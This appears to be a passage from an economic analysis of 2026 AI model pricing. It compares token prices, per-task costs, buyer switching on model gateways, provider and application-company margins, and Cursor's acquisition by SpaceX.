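| Cheap | Muse Ember (Meta) | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| Cheap, open-weight | DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.14 | $0.27 |

Anthropic charges 100 times as much for Fable 5.1 as for Haiku 5.5. At the cheap end of the market, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta charge exactly the same price, as sellers of a commodity would. But equal prices don't prove that the price is near cost, because sellers can match each other at a profitable price.

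What customers pay can also change substantially while the input and output prices in the table stay the same. Forkast reports that in September 2026 Anthropic kept both prices unchanged for Fable 5.1 but cut the price of cached input from $1.00 to $0.25 per million tokens. This lowers the cost of a typical request in SemiAnalysis's coding-agent sessions from about 20 cents to less than 10, assuming a perfect cache and a 1,000-token answer.

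At Meta, by contrast, the cost per task rose. Meta began selling access to its models in July 2026, and according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*, it undercut its rivals by charging $1.25 for input and $4.25 for output. It kept these prices for the next versions, but those models used more tokens. Artificial Analysis (2026) estimated that Muse Spark 1.1 cost about $0.26 per task in July and that Muse Spark 1.3 cost $0.55 in September. The test changed slightly between the two dates, so the doubling is approximate.

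### Muse Ember and stronger models

In November 2026 Meta released Muse Ember, its smallest model. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) compares it with other models on an index that combines tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Costs are averages per task in those tests, and brackets show the level of reasoning effort. The figure for Muse Spark comes from Artificial Analysis' *Meta*.

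| Model | Score | Cost per task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Muse Wonder (max) | 44 | $6.95 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (max) | 37 | $2.39 |
| Muse Ember (max) | 36 | $0.14 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (max) | 36 | $0.41 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (max) | 33 | $0.60 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 28 | $0.58 |

Muse Wonder scores eight points more than Muse Ember and costs 50 times as much per task. Whether the extra points are worth the price depends on the work. Ember matched Muse Wonder and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on AutomationBench-AA, one of the office-work tests, so a customer with that kind of work would gain nothing by paying more. But Ember answered only 21% of factual questions correctly and declined to answer 64%.

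Haiku 5.5 has the same score and the same input and output prices as Ember, but it costs nearly three times as much per task because it writes about three times as many output tokens and its cached input costs more. So even when competition has made list prices identical, customers can pay very different amounts per task.

Ember costs about a quarter as much per task as DeepSeek or GLM and scores higher. This comparison is more surprising, because Ember is a closed model and people usually expect open-weight models like the other two to be the cheapest. Meta's advertising income lets it sell tokens at little or no profit, so Ember's low price may reflect a thin margin as well as an efficient model.

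### Price gaps between similar models

If models were a commodity, those of equal quality would cost about the same. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud service Azure. It found that open-weight models cost 90% less than closed models of the same measured intelligence, and that prices for models of similar ability varied widely and persistently. In a later version, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis estimate that the price of a given level of intelligence has fallen roughly a thousandfold.

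A 90% price gap between equally good products is much larger than a commodity market would normally allow. The gap could mean closed providers earn very high margins. If two models each cost $0.50 per million tokens to serve and one sells for $1 while the other sells for $10, their gross margins on computing are 50% and 95%. But the closed model might be larger and cost more to serve, or it might be better at work the tests don't cover. Buyers might also pay extra for reliability, security or a familiar supplier.

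The price gap between open and closed models also looks smaller when measured per task. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis gave the open-weight GLM-5.3 a score of 60 at $0.68 per task. Claude Opus 5 scored 61 at $1.23, so the open model was 45% cheaper rather than 90%. Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.3 also scored 61 but cost $0.55. Open-weight models may have lost some of their price advantage since 2025, or they may use more tokens per task, which token prices don't reflect.

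Closed providers have more room to charge a premium for their most capable models. In October 2026, when Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a harder version of its index, the gap between the best closed and best open-weight models widened from 3 points to 12. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, describes a theory that fits this pattern. When the customers who care least about quality switch to cheap open models, the closed provider's best response is to cut prices for those who care somewhat, since they are the most likely to leave next. A provider could therefore charge much less for its middle models while keeping the premium on its best ones.

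### Why a falling price need not mean a falling margin

A price cut lowers the gross margin only if the price falls faster than the serving cost. If serving is the only cost of revenue, the new margin is:

New gross margin = 1 − (1 − old gross margin) × (factor by which the price fell ÷ factor by which the serving cost fell)

Suppose a provider has a gross margin of 75% and its price per token falls tenfold. The margin stays at 75% if its cost per token also falls tenfold, drops to 50% if the cost falls only fivefold, and rises to 87.5% if the cost falls twentyfold.

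This can be tried with real data from Gundlach and colleagues, who assume that open-weight models sell for little more than the cost of computing. If they are right, the price trend for those models approximates the cost trend, and a faster fall in prices across all models suggests that margins are shrinking. The last row below is hypothetical and uses the sevenfold saving that newer chips could bring.

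| Yearly change | Price falls by a factor of | Cost falls by a factor of | Margin after a year, starting from 75% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science questions | 5.3 | 4.6 | 71% |
| Competition mathematics | 11.7 | 4.7 | 38% |
| Science questions, with a larger saving on chips | 5.3 | 7 | 81% |

Competition would have cut margins by only four percentage points in a year on the science questions, but by 37 on mathematics. The estimates are so uncertain that the price and cost trends may not really differ. For the mathematics test, the plausible range is 5.3 to 25.9 for all models and 1.9 to 11.3 for open-weight ones. Gundlach and colleagues did find one sudden price drop among closed models with middling science scores, with no similar drop among open ones. They suspect that competition caused it.

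These margins also apply only to customers who keep buying last year's level of capability, and many upgrade instead. Demirer and colleagues, quoted by asator in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, found that the token-weighted median intelligence score of models in use rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025. A provider can lose most of its margin on an old model and still do well if its customers have moved to a new one.

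Anthropic's accounts are the clearest example. Its gross margin rose from about 12% in the first half of 2025 to about 85% in the first half of 2026, while the price of any fixed level of capability was falling several-fold a year.

### Anthropic's $600 million

In a filing quoted by Nolan, Anthropic estimated that lower prices offset about $600 million of the revenue gained from higher usage between the second and third quarters of 2026. It attributed this to "price reductions introduced as part of new model versions and contractual discounts".

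Without the price cuts, the same usage would have brought Anthropic about $17.6 billion in third-quarter revenue instead of $17 billion, and revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%. The cuts therefore lowered its average price by about 3.4%. A 3.4% cut every quarter would lower the price by 13% a year, much less than the fall in the price of a fixed level of capability. Anthropic's customers were mostly paying for newer models instead of buying the old performance for less.

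The effect on gross margin was small too. If Anthropic spent 15 cents to deliver each dollar of revenue, a 3.4% price cut would lower its gross margin from 85% to about 84.5%. The effect on operating margin was larger because almost all of the lost revenue would have been profit. Adding back $600 million would raise the adjusted operating margin for the third quarter from 15% to about 18%, close to the previous quarter's 19%. The expensive short-term computing, at perhaps $1.7 billion, had nearly three times the effect of the price cuts.

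These calculations assume that customers would have used the models just as much at the old prices. If the cuts led them to use more, Anthropic lost less than $600 million. But the estimate probably leaves out revenue lost when customers switched from an expensive Claude model to a cheaper one, because companies usually count that as a change in what they sold and not as a price cut. The lower price for cached input on Fable 5.1 applied for only one month of the quarter, so its full effect will first appear in Anthropic's fourth-quarter results.

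## What buyers' choices show

In a commodity market, buyers substitute one seller's product for another's whenever the second is cheaper. The test for AI models is therefore whether buyers switch to save money when the quality is the same. Frequent switching alone doesn't prove that models are a commodity, because buyers who care a lot about quality also switch often, each time a better model comes out.

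Most of the public evidence comes from gateways, which let software developers use many companies' models through one connection. OpenRouter publishes the most detailed figures. Vercel, a web-hosting company, reports monthly on its gateway.

### Tokens and spending

Chinese models, most of them open-weight, process far more tokens on OpenRouter than American ones. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that six of the nine most-used models in the week to 22 November were Chinese. Together they processed 111 trillion tokens, while the three American models processed 19 trillion. A year earlier, only one of the top nine was Chinese.

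Spending is distributed very differently. OpenRouter's customers spend the most on writing software to a specification. Claude Opus 5.5 received 22% of that money, and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10% (OpenRouter figures, in 陈, 2026, *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus*).

According to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 processed 326 trillion tokens in the thirty days to early December, ten times as many as Opus 5.5. If customers sent nine input tokens for each output token, paid list prices without caching discounts, and paid the same for V4.1 as for V4 Flash, they spent about $50 million on the DeepSeek model and $180 million on Opus, because Opus has a much higher price per token.

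Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) measures spending directly. In June 2026, open-weight models processed 29% of tokens on the gateway but received less than 4% of the spending, while Anthropic's models processed 32% and received 61%. Customers paid at least about 14 times as much for an Anthropic token as for an open-weight one. Cheap models didn't lower the average price at first. In May, DeepSeek's share of tokens jumped from under 1% to 17%, yet customers paid almost 20% more per token than in April (Vercel, 2026).

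Neither gateway is typical of the whole market. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who chose it because they want to be able to switch, and its figures leave out ChatGPT, large companies' direct contracts, sales through Amazon or Microsoft, and models that companies run on their own computers. Even $180 million a month for Opus would be only about 3% of Anthropic's revenue. Mozilla.ai's *The Misunderstood Small Model Market* disputes OpenRouter's finding that small models are losing ground, because their makers design them to run efficiently and their use on companies' own computers may never pass through a gateway.

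### How quickly buyers switch

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked 358 models on OpenRouter weekly from February 2024 to October 2026. They treated each release as a separate model and estimated its revenue from its token use and list price. They called a model "frontier" if its capability was in the top tenth of those available when it arrived.

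The typical frontier model lost half its share of revenue within 12 weeks of its launch period and three-quarters within 20 weeks. After a year it had 4% of its original share. Its revenue in dollars hardly changed, because spending on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold that year. Nearly all of that growth went to other models.

Zhang and colleagues attribute about four-fifths of the lost share to newer models from rival developers and between a tenth and a third to the developer's own newer models. These estimates depend on assumptions about how buyers choose, because rivals release comparable models so often that there are almost no months without a release to use for comparison.

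Customers can switch models but stay with the same provider, as happened with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In early 2025, it received more than 80% of the money spent on OpenRouter. It lost three-quarters of that share within four weeks of Anthropic releasing its successor.

Loyalty to the makers of open-weight models seems particularly weak. *The ATOM Report (2026)* shows Meta's share of tokens on OpenRouter falling from 37% in January 2025 to zero by August, and DeepSeek's falling from a peak of 76% in June 2025 to 31% the following January. *State of AI (2026)*, a study of 100 trillion tokens by OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz, found that by late 2025 no open model had more than a quarter of open-model tokens.

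A recent change at the top of the market was just as abrupt. Radar Digital's *Google surpasses Anthropic on OpenRouter for the first time in 2026* (2026) reports that after Google released Gemini 4 Neon in November, its share of Google and Anthropic's combined revenue on OpenRouter rose by more than ten percentage points in a week, to 51.5%. OpenRouter's head of insights, quoted in 中财网's *Gemini模型表现突出 谷歌AI支出反超Anthropic* (2026), said developers had moved mainly because Gemini was good at complex coding, and that price mattered less. Google's lead may be brief, since use of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 rose 46% in the week to 7 December.

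### Price or quality

Price elasticity is the percentage change in sales when a price rises by 1%. It is enormous for a single wheat farmer, but Zhang and colleagues' main estimate for AI models is about −0.7, so a model that costs 10% more than a similar one sells only about 7% fewer tokens.

That figure is probably too small. If it were right, providers could raise prices, lose few customers and take in more money. The estimate compares different models, and the expensive ones may have advantages that tests don't measure, which would make buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. Zhang and colleagues tried two other methods:

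- They looked at what happened to usage after providers changed a model's price. This gave an elasticity of roughly −0.9, with a plausible range from −0.4 to −1.5.
- They worked backwards from providers' gross margins and from how prices vary with quality, which gave values up to about −2. The margin calculation assumes that providers already charge the most profitable price, so it can't prove that they do.

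Even at −2, a 10% price rise would cost a provider about 17% of its sales, nowhere near what happens in a wheat market.

Buyers respond much more to quality. If price and other features are equal, a model that is one standard deviation more capable than another gets about 15 times the share of tokens. A standard deviation measures how widely the models' test results vary, and here it is about as much as the best models improve in a year. Combined with the elasticities, this implies that a model a year behind must be roughly 4 to 50 times cheaper to sell as many tokens. The range is very wide, but its lower half fits the five- to tenfold yearly fall that Gundlach and colleagues measured in the price of a fixed level of capability.

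Sellers don't seem to fear small price differences either. They changed list prices in only 3.5% of the weeks that Zhang and colleagues studied. Two companies raised the price of a heavily used model, Google with Gemini 2.5 Flash in July 2025 and DeepSeek with V4 Flash in August 2026. Both had launched the model at a low price and waited until developers had adopted it, which resembles the "Dominate" strategy that Xu and colleagues describe.

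### Using several models at once

Customers who use a lot of AI rarely depend on one model. On Vercel's gateway, most applications with at least a million requests use 11 or more models, while those with the fewest requests mostly use one. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* reports that heavy users average more than 30.

Using several models could mean that they are interchangeable or that each does something the others can't. *Demand for LLMs (2025)* says OpenRouter lets developers name a fallback, a second model that takes over under conditions they choose. A fallback has to be a reasonable substitute for the first model. But many companies use different models for different work. Sacra's *Anthropic Leads Multi-Model Enterprise Stacks*, based on an interview with the head of the gateway company Kong, describes teams that use Claude for code and long documents and send simpler requests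 to cheaper models. Kong sells the software that does this sorting, so it has a reason to emphasise this practice.

Using several models also lowers switching costs. A gateway customer can change models by editing one line of text, but still has to check that the new one does the job properly. Zhang and colleagues estimate that about half of the eventual shift to a better model happens within five and a half weeks. They suggest that heavy users recover the cost of testing within weeks and that light users may never recover it.

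Large companies that don't use the gateways have more to change when they switch models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) argues that customers often buy a whole service rather than a model. They may stay because the model is bundled with other software, because their staff know the product, or because they trust the provider's contract.

These ties slow switching without preventing it. Rolfes estimates from Menlo Ventures data that OpenAI's share of companies' spending on language models fell from 50% in late 2024 to 27% in the first quarter of 2026, while Anthropic's rose from 24% to 40%. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, and the 2026 figures are interpolated, so the exact shares are doubtful. But Anthropic's much faster revenue growth is consistent with it having overtaken OpenAI. Consumers have moved too. Rolfes reports that ChatGPT's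 share of visits to AI websites fell from 87% to 65% in a year.

Customers sometimes leave for reasons unrelated to price or quality. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product, according to a *Forbes* report cited by Sacra.

### Anthropic's 900%

Net revenue retention is what a company's customers from a year ago spend now, as a percentage of what they spent then, counting those who left as zero. Rolfes gives 120% as the mark of a good SaaS company. Anthropic's figure was about 900% at the end of September 2026, so its customers from a year earlier were together spending about nine times as much.

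This proves that Anthropic's existing customers wanted much more of its product, but it is weak evidence of loyalty. Suppose a company spent $1 million on AI models last year, all of it with Anthropic, and spends $20 million this year, $9 million of it with Anthropic. Anthropic's net revenue retention for that customer is 900%, but its share of the customer's spending has fallen from 100% to 45%. Retention across all customers would also be 900% if half of them left and the other half spent 18 times as much.

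Gross revenue retention, which counts spending cuts and departures but ignores increases, would be a better test. Net revenue retention would also be more useful if growth slowed, because rapid expansion by a few customers couldn't so easily offset revenue lost from others.

Rolfes reports that OpenAI keeps 88% of its business customers for at least a year and compares this unfavourably with the 120% benchmark. But the 88% appears to be a share of customers, while the benchmark is for net revenue retention. If the customers who stayed spent 40% more on average, OpenAI's net revenue retention would be 123%, slightly above the benchmark.

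Over 12 months, Anthropic got 74% of its revenue, or $26.1 billion, from about 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000. These customers averaged $2.2 million each, while the other 40 million averaged about $230. The large customers have the most to gain from testing alternatives. One that spends $2.2 million a year and could move half of its work to a model at a tenth of the price would save nearly $1 million, enough to pay several engineers to manage the change.

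### How good the cheap substitutes are

In early July 2026, the best open-weight model was about five points behind the best closed model on Artificial Analysis's index. Then the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which scored 57. Taboga ranks it third, tied with Claude Opus 4.8 and behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By the autumn, open-weight models had nearly caught up on the index's old tests but were 12 points behind on the harder version introduced in October.

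As they improved, the best of them also became less cheap. Kimi K3 cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, between five and seven times as much as DeepSeek's R1 at its launch in January 2025. Taboga compares what it cost to run Artificial Analysis's full set of tests:

| Model | Cost of running the tests | Output tokens per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | $5,631 | 73 |
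| Claude Opus 4.8 | $3,753 | 58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $3,443 | 69 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | $2,437 | 33 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | $712 | 177 |
| Grok 4.5 | $640 | 52 |

Kimi K3 was 35% cheaper to run than Opus 4.8, which had a similar score, but it was also much slower. Moonshot soon had to pause new subscriptions because it couldn't serve everyone. However, Sacra notes that buyers can also get Kimi K3 from American firms such as Fireworks, which run it on servers in the United States and don't keep customers' data. This removes one common reason for avoiding Chinese models.

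Investors seem to have viewed Kimi K3 mainly as a substitute for other Chinese models. Between 15 and 17 July, Z.ai's shares fell 35% and MiniMax's 17%, while futures tied to the then-unlisted Anthropic and OpenAI fell 2% and 5%. Taboga warns that other news also moved markets on those days, and the futures may have traded too little for their prices to be reliable.

American companies are interested in open-weight models too. The *Financial Times*, cited in 鉅亨網's *#openrouter 新聞*, found that executives mentioned open-weight or open-source models six times as often in August and September 2026 as a year earlier. Some of those mentions may not have led to use, but a report by two Republican committee chairs in the US House of Representatives names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users of Chinese open-weight models. The report says companies choose Chinese models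 because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

The chairs consider this a security risk, want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and warn that removing them later would take years. That warning seems inconsistent with the behavior of OpenRouter's customers, who replace models within weeks. It is more plausible for a company that has further trained a downloaded model on its own data and built its products around it. Such a company may face higher switching costs than one that rents a closed model, even though nobody can raise the price of the weights it has already downloaded.

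### The cost of a failed attempt

A cheap model saves little if employees have to correct its mistakes. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, tries to measure this. He imagines an office task that takes 60,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens per attempt, and he assumes that each failure costs $17, or about ten minutes of an employee's time. If a model fails, it tries again until it succeeds:

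Cost per completed task = (token cost per attempt + cost of a failure × chance of failure) ÷ chance of success

| | Claude Opus 4.8 | Muse Spark 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token cost per attempt | $0.60 | $0.13 |
| Assumed chance of success | 90% | 75% |
| Average attempts per completed task | 1.11 | 1.33 |
| Token cost per completed task | $0.67 | $0.17 |
| Cost of failures per completed task | $1.89 | $5.67 |
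| **Total** | **$2.56** | **$5.83** |

A finished task costs more than twice as much with Muse Spark as with the other model, even though Muse Spark's tokens cost about a quarter as much. The arithmetic is right, but the result depends almost entirely on the $17 and the two success rates. Rolfes assumed the success rates rather than measuring them. If Muse Spark succeeded 87.6% of the time instead of 75%, a finished task would cost the same with either model.

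With the same success rates, Opus is cheaper whenever a failure costs more than $2.24, or about 80 seconds of the employee's time, so the $17 matters less than it seems to. Rolfes overstates the case when he writes that the cheap model wins only if failure is free. By his own calculation, it costs less overall whenever a failure costs less than $2.24. That would include work where a program checks the answer automatically, and probably much of the drafting and internal searching for which he puts the cost of failure near zero.

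He also assumes that every model uses the same number of tokens, and so calls Opus's advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol "airtight" at equal reliability, because Sol's output tokens cost more. But in the tests that Taboga cites, Sol cost 8% less to run than Opus. Although those tests aren't office tasks, they cast doubt on the assumption of equal token counts.

The most important assumption is that failures are independent, so a model that fails once has the same chance of success on its next try. Rolfes acknowledges that this is unrealistic, since a model that misunderstands a task tends to misunderstand it again, and concludes that the expensive model's true advantage is larger than he calculated. That is right if a customer has to use one model for everything, but not if the customer can recognise the hard tasks in advance.

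Suppose that 75 out of 100 tasks are easy and both models always complete them. Muse Spark never completes the other 25, while Opus completes each of them in 60% of attempts. The average success rates are still 75% for Muse Spark and 90% for Opus.

| Choice | Total cost of 100 tasks | Paid to Anthropic | Paid to Meta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus for everything | $353 | $70 | – |
| Muse Spark for easy tasks, Opus for hard ones | $318 | $25 | $9 |
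| Muse Spark first, Opus after each failure | $746 | $25 | $13 |

The table omits Muse Spark alone because it would never finish the hard tasks. Trying it first on every task is also a bad choice, since each of its 25 failures costs $17. But a customer that can sort the tasks beforehand saves 10%, and Anthropic loses 64% of its revenue from that customer. Opus would then account for 36% of the customer's tokens and 73% of its spending. Similarly, Anthropic had 32% of tokens and 61% of spending on Vercel's gateway.

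An expensive model can therefore be well worth its price on hard tasks and still lose most of its sales, as customers get better at identifying easy tasks and sending them to cheaper models. The customer saves little in this example because failures on the hard tasks account for most of the total cost. A company with few hard tasks would save a larger share.

### Which tasks look like a commodity

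Zhang and colleagues estimated how buyers behave in different kinds of work. The last column of the table shows how many times more tokens a model would process if it were one standard deviation more capable than an otherwise similar model.

| Use | Share of classified tokens | Time for a frontier model to lose half its share | Effect of being more capable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programming | 51% | 9 weeks | 21 times |
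| Role-play | 10% | 29 weeks | 9 times |
| Finance | 2.5% | 19 weeks | 9 times |
| Translation | 0.9% | no measurable loss | 6 times |
| Legal work | 0.9% | 22 weeks | 5 times |
| Trivia | 0.1% | 37 weeks | 1.7 times |

The estimates in the last column use data up to May 2025, and any of them could be off by a factor of two or more. Adding data up to October 2026 lowers them all, but programming still has the highest and trivia the lowest.

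AI for programming is furthest from a commodity. Its buyers switch models fastest, and they switch to better ones. Automatic tests catch many programming errors at little cost, which should favour cheap models in Rolfes's formula. Buyers may pay for the best models anyway because failures are correlated, so retrying doesn't help when a model can't solve the problem. They may also do so for long jobs in which an early mistake spoils hours of later work.

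Trivia is at the other extreme, with buyers almost indifferent to quality. Personal assistants also look close to a commodity. Google's share of personal-assistant tokens on Vercel's gateway fell by more than half in one month of 2026, while DeepSeek's more than tripled. Vercel found that most of the share Google lost across all uses of the gateway went to DeepSeek. Simple sorting and first drafts probably belong in this group too, because a cheap model does them well enough and mistakes do little harm.

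Translation and legal work are harder to classify because buyers there change models slowly, which could mean either that an old model is good enough or that testing a new one is expensive. Expensive testing is the more likely explanation in legal work, where mistakes can have serious consequences.

The tasks that look like a commodity use many tokens but bring in little money. That could change as customers use open-weight models for harder work. These models' share of spending on Vercel's gateway more than doubled in July 2026, to nearly 9%, while their share of tokens rose only from 29% to 36%. Customers therefore paid more per open-weight token, relative to the average, than before, perhaps because some had moved to Kimi K3 or other expensive open models. One month at one gateway is thin evidence, but it is consistent with open-weight models starting to compete for the work that brings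 closed providers most of their revenue.

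## Which firms in the AI supply chain keep the profit

The figures for 2025 and 2026 mostly indicate that companies building applications on AI models have lower margins than their suppliers. People who expect models to become a commodity usually expect the profit to move to these application companies, but the margins suggest that this had not happened by then.

Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter to 25 October 2026. The best-known benchmark for young application companies is *State of AI 2025* (2025), a study of AI start-ups by the venture capital firm Bessemer Venture Partners. The table compares Nvidia's margin and Bessemer's figures with the margins of model providers and ordinary software companies.

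| Layer | Company or group | Gross margin | Operating margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | Nvidia, quarter to October 2026 | 75% | 67% |
| Models | Anthropic, 2026 | about 85% (first half) | −3% (third quarter) |
| Models | OpenAI, 2025 | 33% or 43% | −160% |
| Applications | Bessemer's fastest-growing start-ups | about 25% | – |
| Applications | Bessemer's steadier start-ups | about 60% | – |
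| Older software | Median listed SaaS company, early 2026 | 76% | 3% |

Anthropic's gross margin was higher than Nvidia's, but research and other costs used up all of its gross profit. Nvidia's operating expenses, including research, were only 8% of its revenue. The table omits cloud companies because their margin on renting out chips depends heavily on how long the chips stay useful.

### One dollar of customer spending

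Suppose a customer pays $1 to an application company that uses Anthropic's models. Anthropic rents computing power from a cloud company, which buys Nvidia chips for its data centres. The next table shows how many cents each company keeps after paying its suppliers, first for a steady application company and then for a fast-growing one.

| Who keeps the money | Steady application | Fast-growing application | Basis |
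| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Application company | 60.0 | 25.0 | Documented: Bessemer's averages |
| Its suppliers of hosting, support and payments | 10.0 | 10.0 | Assumed |
| Anthropic, after all computing | 12.6 | 27.3 | Documented: computing took 58% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Cloud company | 5.2 | 11.3 | Assumed: it keeps 30% of what it receives |
| Electricity, buildings and other equipment | 3.5 | 7.5 | Assumed: 20% of what the cloud company receives |
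| Nvidia | 6.5 | 14.1 | Margin documented, but chips' half share of cloud revenue assumed |
| Nvidia's suppliers | 2.2 | 4.8 | The rest of the chip money |

The steady application company keeps 60 cents of the dollar but still has to pay its engineers and salespeople out of that, so the 60 cents is weaker evidence than it seems that application companies will keep the most profit. Nvidia has few remaining expenses, so about 5.8 of its 6.5 cents are operating profit. Anthropic earns about 2.5 cents before its donation charge, although it takes in more than three times as much money as Nvidia.

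The split also depends on whether training costs are included. Without them, Anthropic keeps 25.5 of the 30 cents it receives from the steady company, based on its delivery costs for the first half of 2026, and the cloud and chip companies share at most 4.5 cents. Leaving training out is the better way to judge what one more sale is worth to Anthropic, but over several years Anthropic also has to pay for training out of the same 30 cents.

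A good part of the spending on AI chips goes to companies other than Nvidia, such as Google, whose chips Anthropic leases through Broadcom. Besides the Google contracts, *Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill, SpaceX's AI Profit* (Parekh, 2026) lists commitments by Anthropic of $110 billion to Amazon's cloud, $31 billion to Microsoft and up to $86 billion to the smaller cloud companies Nscale and Lambda. Google earns money from Anthropic through both cloud computing and chips. It also owns part of Anthropic and sells a competing model.

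### What application companies keep

Bessemer divides successful AI start-ups into two groups. "Supernovas" reach about $40 million of annual recurring revenue (subscription revenue scaled up to a year) in their first year of sales and $125 million in their second. "Shooting Stars" start at about $3 million and take four years to reach $103 million. Supernovas have gross margins of about 25%, according to OpenLink Software's summary of Bessemer's study, *The State of AI 2025*. Shooting Stars have gross margins of about 60%, according to Bessemer's text as reproduced in Next Big Teng's *The State of AI 2025*.

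The sample was small and far from random. According to NanoBits, Bessemer studied 20 fast-growing start-ups, including the search company Perplexity, the medical-notes company Abridge and the coding company Cursor. In its slides, Bessemer credits the growth figures to its own portfolio data, and the firm has invested more than $1 billion in AI since 2023. Because an investor chose successful companies, the study can show what success looked like in 2025 but is very weak evidence about a typical application company.

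A company with a low margin can also be as good a business as one with a high margin. At the end of its second year, a Supernova has $125 million of revenue and about $31 million of gross profit, while a Shooting Star has $12 million of revenue and $7 million of gross profit. The Supernova's early lead could be worth a lot if its costs per customer fall, but if its customers came because it was selling computing too cheaply, they will leave when it raises its prices.

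ICONIQ's survey, which found an average margin of 45% on AI products in 2025, is newer and much larger, but it also comes from an investor. ICONIQ backs software companies and, Sacra reports, co-led two of Anthropic's funding rounds, so it has a stake in both sides. Standard Metrics' *Q2 2025 Startup Benchmarking Report*, which covers AI start-ups with at least $20 million of annualized revenue, found "some cracks" in their gross margins but no serious decline.

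Some of these margins may be overstated. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* reports that some start-ups book part of their inference spending as marketing, as OpenAI probably does with the cost of serving free users. A survey that asks executives for their gross margin will record whichever figure they use.

Average margins on AI applications seem to have risen since 2024. Anthropic's margin rose much more over the same period, from −94% in 2024 to about 85% in early 2026. Cheaper computing can raise margins for both application companies and model providers, so rising application margins don't prove that profit is moving away from the providers.

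### Cursor

Cursor makes an AI code editor. For most of its history it bought the AI from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Futurum Group's *Why SpaceX-Cursor Works for Both* says it paid open-market rates despite its size. 鲍's *AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路* cites a report in which an employee said Cursor had once provided 40 to 50% of Anthropic's revenue.

Cursor's annualized revenue grew from $1 billion in November 2025 to $2.7 billion the following spring, but its gross margin in the quarter ending in January 2026 was −23%. Contrary Research's *Cursor's $60 Billion Escape Hatch* puts the company's loss for the last fiscal year at nearly $900 million.

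Cursor's flat monthly plan seems to have caused much of its margin problem. Newcomer reported earlier that a minority of individual developers ran up huge bills that Cursor had to pay to Anthropic. Companies paid partly by the seat and partly by use, and Cursor earned far better margins on them. According to Sacra, by April 2026 large companies provided about 60% of revenue and their accounts had positive gross margins, while individual accounts were still losing money.

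Cursor also reduced its bill by making its own model, Composer. On 5 January 2026, its chief executive, Michael Truell, told employees to cancel every unnecessary meeting and build the model. Cursor started from Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.5 and trained it further for programming. It says more than 85% of the work behind Composer 2.5, released in May, was its own. Sacra says earlier versions of Composer, and sending more requests to cheaper models, lifted Cursor's overall gross margin slightly above zero by April.

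Cursor could raise its gross margin from −23% to zero by switching a fairly small share of its work to a cheaper model. Suppose it spent $110 on bought models and $13 on everything else for each $100 of revenue. If it moved about a quarter of the work to a model that cost a fifth as much to run, it would save $23 and break even.

Part of that improvement comes from accounting. When Cursor buys tokens from Anthropic, it counts the full price as a cost of revenue, including the part that helps pay for Anthropic's research. When Cursor trains its own model, Composer, it would normally book the training as research, which doesn't reduce gross margin. An application company that makes its own model can therefore report a higher gross margin even if it saves no money overall. Starting from Moonshot's open-weight model makes a real saving more likely, because Moonshot has already paid for the most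 expensive part of the training.

#### The sale to SpaceX

In early 2026 Cursor tried to raise billions of dollars at a valuation of $50 billion. According to Contrary Research, late-stage investors such as ICONIQ weren't interested, in many cases because they had just put money into OpenAI and Anthropic. Cursor still lined up $2 billion from Nvidia and two venture firms, but cancelled the round after making a deal in April with SpaceX, which owns the model developer xAI. Under the deal, SpaceX could either buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay it $10 billion for their joint work.

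SpaceX completed the purchase in August. In its announcement, Cursor (2026) said it would have access to the largest fleet of AI chips in the world and could offer customers better models at lower cost.

Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* puts the $60 billion price at 15 times Cursor's annualized revenue, which implies revenue of about $4 billion. It also gives a gross margin of about −20%, probably the January figure, since Sacra's other account has the margin slightly above zero by April. A 10% yearly return on $60 billion would be $6 billion, more than Cursor's entire revenue, so SpaceX either expects very fast growth or wanted something other than Cursor's profit. PitchBook's sceptical note *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026) points to Cursor's coding data and engineers, which could improve xAI's lagging Grok models. SpaceX paid in its own highly valued shares, which made the price easier to accept.

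Cursor's history partly supports both sides of the argument about applications. A buyer valued its product and customers at $60 billion, and the founders and investors who created that value were paid for it. But Cursor earned almost no gross profit while it bought its models from competitors, and it gave up its independence to get computing power.

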